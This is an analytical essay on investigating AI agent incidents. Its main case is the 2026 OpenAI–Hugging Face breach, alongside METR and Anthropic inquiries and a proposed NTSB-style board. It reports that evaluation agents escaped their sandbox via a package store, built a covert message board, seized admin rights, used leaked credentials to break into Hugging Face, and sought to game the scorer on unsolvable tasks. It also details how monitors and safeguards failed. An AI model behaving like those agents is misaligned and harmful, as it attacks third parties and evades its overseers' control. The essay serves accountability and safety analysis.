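METR published a broader proposal the day before the two sides reached their agreement. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. They would interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour and try to identify the training runs that reinforced it. They would also ask which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

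Anthropic also agreed to an inquiry by METR, and found the fourth break-in while preparing for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the break-in, while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR appears to have published no findings from the inquiry so far. Its list of updates included none by 5 November, but the list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it is only weak evidence that no findings were published.

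Anthropic could veto publication of a separate review of one of its risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms. The veto still matters because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to appear.

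Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for outside evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Such evaluators could record warnings before an accident, which would reduce the problem of hindsight for a later investigator. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it is taking steps to become such an evaluator.

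### An accident board for AI

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and witnesses, so its aviation investigators do not need an airline's permission to gather evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and documents. The board invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute technical experts but excludes lawyers and claimants' representatives. It then determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot enforce them.

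The NTSB does not decide who is liable, and US law bars its conclusions about the cause from lawsuits for damages. Claimants can still use its investigators' factual reports. This separation makes it easier for people to talk openly, and lets the board criticise a design without deciding whether anyone should have known better. The drawback is that victims have to prove fault separately.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for AI, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, the law would allow investigations only after defined triggers, limit them to the incident and safeguard certain confidential information. Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in did so at OpenAI's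 discretion.

A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The government would receive more reports but might not have anyone to investigate them. Many reports together can still be useful. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and use them to find patterns that no single case would show.

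The aviation model would need some changes. Wreckage usually stays where it fell, but an agent's logs may expire within a month and its developer may replace the model sooner, so an AI board would have to issue preservation orders within hours. The board would also depend on a few large developers for expertise, and it would often be investigating those same developers. The NTSB also relies on the aircraft manufacturers it investigates, but it has had decades to build its own staff.

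A board with a high threshold for opening a case would probably never investigate the ticket company's four years of lost orders. If it did, and Congress copied the aviation rules, the company could not use the board's conclusion about the cause in court. But the company could use the investigators' factual report, and would benefit from the order that stopped the software firm and the hosting company from deleting their logs.

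## A full example: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, is the best-documented case for testing whether harm done by agents was unforeseeable or negligent, although no accident board has examined it. OpenAI has published a technical report with many events timed to the minute, and Wijk and colleagues have analysed the agents' transcripts. The agents broke in while OpenAI was running them in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards, and most of them used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was therefore developer, deployer and user at once, so nobody can argue about which of the three should have acted.

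### From the first note to the break-in

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could download software through Artifactory, an internet-connected package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. The trouble began in this store in the spring, while OpenAI was still training new research models.

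| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file | Nothing, as far as anyone has said |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet and used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face | At about this time, a team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
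| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' heavy activity crashed the store | Staff opened a security incident, found the administrator accounts and rebuilt the store |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and began a new message board | No known alert |
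| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed, and shared them | No known alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | No known alert |
| 19–20 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to begin stopping the runs; the next day they made the connection to Hugging Face |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits more than eight days after the break-in began, while following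 up an alert about its own systems.

### Where the accounts differ

Sources give different dates for the start of the attack because they start from different events. OpenAI dates it to 10 July in one passage, when an agent found the credentials, and to 11 July in another, when Hugging Face's systems first disclosed secrets. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its figures to about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half days inside its systems. Counting back from 13 July, the campaign began on 9 July, when agents broke into somebody else's application on the cloud service Modal. The same count puts the intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July, which fits OpenAI's log.

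Nguyen and colleagues make a more important mistake about the number of agents. They list about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages under 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted those agents and messages between 8 and 13 July, on the later message board. There is no public count for June, and the on-call staff who let the run continue that month would look much worse if they had been watching a network of that size.

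Nguyen and colleagues also describe a 64-day sequence of failures, from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the research model. Only the 46 days from 26 May to 11 July are relevant to the harm to Hugging Face, because nothing OpenAI did later could have prevented the break-in.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI said. OpenAI's technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission, although OpenAI attaches "with the benefit of hindsight" to both.

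### What OpenAI had to foresee

A company that tests whether a model can break into software should expect that the model may try to break into the software around it. OpenAI did expect this, since it says it designed the sandbox's network controls to guard against risks that included unauthorised outbound activity. In the level of detail needed to choose precautions, the harm was that an agent under test would get out and attack someone else's system. OpenAI foresaw that harm, so the dispute is about whether it took enough care.

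OpenAI did not foresee that hundreds of agents would do this together, and neither did some well-informed outsiders. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with Wijk, later wrote that she had been very wrong about several aspects of it, including the scale of the attack and the amount of secret messaging. Cotra had no stake in excusing OpenAI, so her surprise is good evidence that few people would have predicted so many agents acting together. It is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI should have expected by July, because Cotra had not seen the notes and alerts from May and June.

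### What testing could have shown

Ordinary tests would easily have missed the coordination. The usual detection formula assumes that runs don't influence each other, and these did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A tester who ran the agents one at a time would have learned little about how they behave in a group.

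OpenAI didn't have to imagine a group, however, because its agents had been leaving each other notes since May. After rebuilding the store, the company could have cut the store's own internet connection, let the same agents run for a few days and watched what they tried. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July and soon after the evaluations resumed. So even a short rehearsal would probably have shown that they were looking for another way out.

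### How complete the record is

The outside investigators had good records from the week of the attack but few from the weeks before it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July but say virtually all their data came from 7 July or later, so the two accounts agree in practice. For that week, the investigators had the agents' messages and most of their transcripts, which are reliable apart from small gaps and alterations.

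The public has only OpenAI's account of the earlier decisions, which matter most for judging negligence. OpenAI covers the on-call staff's advice of 27 June in a single sentence and gives no reasons for it. The agreed terms also kept the investigators from judging OpenAI's safeguards or its response. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is a strong word, but the two reports do contain less evidence about whether OpenAI was careless than their length suggests.

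### What the agents could reach

Every sandbox could reach the package store, and the store could reach the internet. Many of the research workloads also shared a single credential for the store. OpenAI acknowledges that in May the agents used that credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. The access they had in practice already let each agent leave text for the others. An engineer who mapped that access in April could have marked this, although seeing why it mattered would have taken some imagination.

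Reaching the internet was different because the agents had to exploit flaws in the store's software. OpenAI describes the flaws used in the July escape as previously unknown, and the agents also used new flaws in Hugging Face's systems. This is OpenAI's best evidence for unforeseeable emergence, since it could not have found these flaws on any list of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI also had several layers of protection, one of which blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July.

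I give this evidence less weight than OpenAI does. Nobody could have named the flaws in advance, but OpenAI was running ExploitGym to learn how well its models could attack software. By 6 July it knew that agents had found a new flaw in this store, because it reported the flaw to the manufacturer that day. A second flaw was a realistic possibility, but OpenAI blocked only the route it knew about and left the store connected to both sides.

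Some of what the agents used was already public. They used Hugging Face credentials that the platform's users had exposed. When agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, one step relied on a published flaw. That step played no part in the harm to Hugging Face, but it suggests that OpenAI was behind on routine fixes to its research systems.

### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store both as a message board and as a route through the network. On 5 July, other evidence showed that agents had taken administrator control of the store.

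OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the message board or its significance. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because OpenAI's own responders had identified the board eight days earlier and their knowledge normally counts as the company's. The gap between what the responders and the leaders knew suggests that the fault lay more in how OpenAI passed information along than in anyone's indifference to risk. Nguyen and colleagues describe the May signs as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden", but the public facts show only that staff looked into the June alert and judged it less serious than it was.

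The most damaging detail for OpenAI may be a little-noticed event on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated research run used Hugging Face users' credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this is connected to the July attack, but its own systems logged the requests six weeks before the break-in. If anyone read those log entries at the time, OpenAI had actual knowledge of very nearly this harm. If nobody did, a reasonable inquiry into the forbidden internet access would probably have found them.

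Stopping would have been less of a burden than most precautions, because no customer was waiting for the research model's results and a pause would mainly have delayed the work. To use invented figures, if a three-week pause in the evaluations would have cost OpenAI $1 million and a break-in at another company would have caused $20 million of damage, pausing was worthwhile at any chance of a break-in above 5%. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May and June, so on 7 July a careful person could hardly have put the chance much below 5%.

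OpenAI can fairly reply that it acted on the alert. It took the store offline within a day, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known route and told the manufacturer. Many companies would have done less. It can also say that on 27 June its staff had seen agents misusing an internal service, not attacking outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute, which stopped its own exercise within about an hour of noticing a problem, had much clearer evidence of danger. These points are fairly persuasive about 27 June but less so about 7 July. OpenAI knew that day that agents had taken over the store, yet it restarted the same kind of evaluation two days later.

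### Tasks that nobody had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The figure doesn't show that the impossible tasks alone caused the attack, because agents with hard tasks also worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board. But Wijk and colleagues found the same connection in the transcripts. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat, came across the store and discovered the other agents. Many already had a correct answer when they attacked Hugging Face. They wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked because they wrongly believed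 it would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions, while its blog post is closer to the investigators' account.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's lower figure counts only tasks with no correct answer, so it may leave out some that models solved another way. It makes sense for OpenAI to keep unsolved tasks in a test, because a new model might be the first to solve them, but it had less reason to give agents enormous budgets for such tasks without any safe way to give up. OpenAI had studied this kind of cheating for about ten years, and the episodes of 8 and 12 May had both begun when an agent received a task it could not complete.

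Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI later found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. Reviewers found the increase using monitoring tools that OpenAI had improved after the incident, so it isn't clear whether anyone could have seen it in June.

### What OpenAI's later tests prove

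OpenAI has since done something close to an ablation. It built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that its production harness and system prompt can reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This is strong evidence that the incident depended on how OpenAI had set up the agents as well as on the model.

The 100-fold figure is less exact than it sounds. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many runs they included. In its technical report, it attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of its coding agent, Codex, in another. The harness and the system prompt also changed together, so nobody can tell which caused the fall. A better prompt alone seems an odd explanation, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew their actions were out of bounds. Even a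 100-fold fall might not have prevented the attack. If there had been 7 agents instead of 700, one of them might still have found the credentials, although they could not have pooled their work on nearly the same scale.

OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitors, which are AI systems that read what an agent writes as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had adjusted the monitors it used to review the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation", to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It doesn't say how much of that adjustment went into the system it now runs.

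The result therefore proves that the agents' writing contained visible signs of danger before the break-in, and that a monitor set up to look for them can detect them. It doesn't prove that the monitors of early July would have detected them. To find out, an investigator would run the monitor version in use on 7 July, unchanged, on the same transcripts, and then on ordinary transcripts to count the false alarms. If there were 20,000 agents and 1% of them set off false alarms, staff would have 200 to check. At half an hour each, that is 100 hours of work, and staff could have spent dozens of those hours before they reached the one real alarm.

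Even a perfect monitor helps only if somebody acts on its alarms. On 27 June, a tool raised an alarm and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym, but the run continued. The case for negligence doesn't depend on the retrospective test, because people had already noticed the problem without the monitor.

The tests do help separate the safeguards that OpenAI had good reason to leave off from those it did not. Its production classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity tasks, so leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the evaluation. A monitor that only observes the agents would not have interfered with the measurement. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it left them off these evaluations, where the agents were most dangerous. Leaving them off had no obvious advantage except to save computing power.

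### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This is the familiar argument from interaction, but OpenAI also writes that the incident should never have occurred and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed. OpenAI's later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

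Wijk and colleagues take no position on fault. They agree with OpenAI that the impossible tasks mattered, and add that the evaluation launched a huge number of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days. Their findings support both sides. Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, which supports emergence. The agents also recognised that they were acting outside their task, so OpenAI can't attribute the attack to an honest misunderstanding by its models.

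In a report for Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues blame conventional failures instead. They say OpenAI's managers missed one warning after another and then chose to resume. Some security specialists agree. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, who calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI failed to detect the later attacks after identifying the store as the agents' main target.

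The Princeton reading is the best explanation of the decisions made in June and July, but it explains the agents' behavior less well. Nguyen and colleagues write that the evaluation "allowed" agents to access the open web, but the agents in the July attack had no direct access and broke through the controls. They also find no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, yet OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were conventional security measures and held for less than two days. Disconnecting the store completely would probably have worked, which supports the Princeton conclusion but also shows that the ordinary standard of repair was no longer enough.

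### A finding for each part

**The coordination** was probably unforeseeable when it began in May. OpenAI had trained models to work together through an official tool, but it would have been hard to predict that they would build their own channel in a package store. By 7 July it was foreseeable because OpenAI's staff had already seen it twice, although the size it reached was still a surprise.

**The escape from isolation** is a mixed case. The particular flaws were unforeseeable, but some kind of escape was foreseeable, and after 5 July it was careless to depend on a store that agents had just taken over. For May and June, the public evidence doesn't justify a finding of negligence, since a reasonable company might have trusted the same layers of protection.

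**The failure to stop** shows the strongest evidence of negligence. OpenAI could have stopped without predicting anything about flaws or collectives. The advice of 27 June looks like a poor judgement that a careful person might have made with partial information. Resuming on 7 July, without monitors and with the store still connected, probably fell short of reasonable care.

**The harm to a third party** was a foreseeable kind of harm, and it followed from the decision to resume the evaluations, because those agents would not otherwise have been running on 11 July. Flaws in Hugging Face's systems and its users' exposed credentials made the attack easier, but they don't excuse OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent, but negligence doesn't require it. Whether Hugging Face could recover purely financial losses is a separate question.

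All four findings rest largely on OpenAI's own account, and unpublished evidence could change them.

| Part | Evidence that would help OpenAI | Evidence that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Proof that the people who saw the board in May took it for a single odd case | An earlier internal warning that agents trained to collaborate might find their own channels |
| Escape | A security review before 7 July that tested the rebuilt store and found it sound | A rejected proposal to cut the store off from the internet |
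| Failure to stop | Notes from 27 June or 7 July that weighed the risk and gave sound reasons | Messages in which staff asked for a halt and managers refused because of a deadline |
| Harm to a third party | Proof that nobody could have recognised the May requests to Hugging Face in the logs | Proof that somebody had read them |

OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence.

### Where the official inquiries stand

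Stan (2026) reported on 4 August, in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Deleting a log after that notice would count heavily against the company.

Several states have gone further and opened inquiries. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in Montana and Florida, and by the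 FTC and a Senate subcommittee. In the most recent state inquiry, Delaware's Department of Justice served a subpoena a year after it had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

None of these inquiries appears to have published a conclusion. Consumer protection law also covers different conduct from negligence law, such as misleading people about safeguards, so OpenAI could be liable under one but not the other. But investigators can subpoena the staff messages that METR and Redwood had no power to demand.

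Former employees may be another source of evidence. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegation and says the three mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals came months after the break-in, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July. Any warnings the three gave before 7 July would be much stronger evidence, and investigators can ask for those by date.
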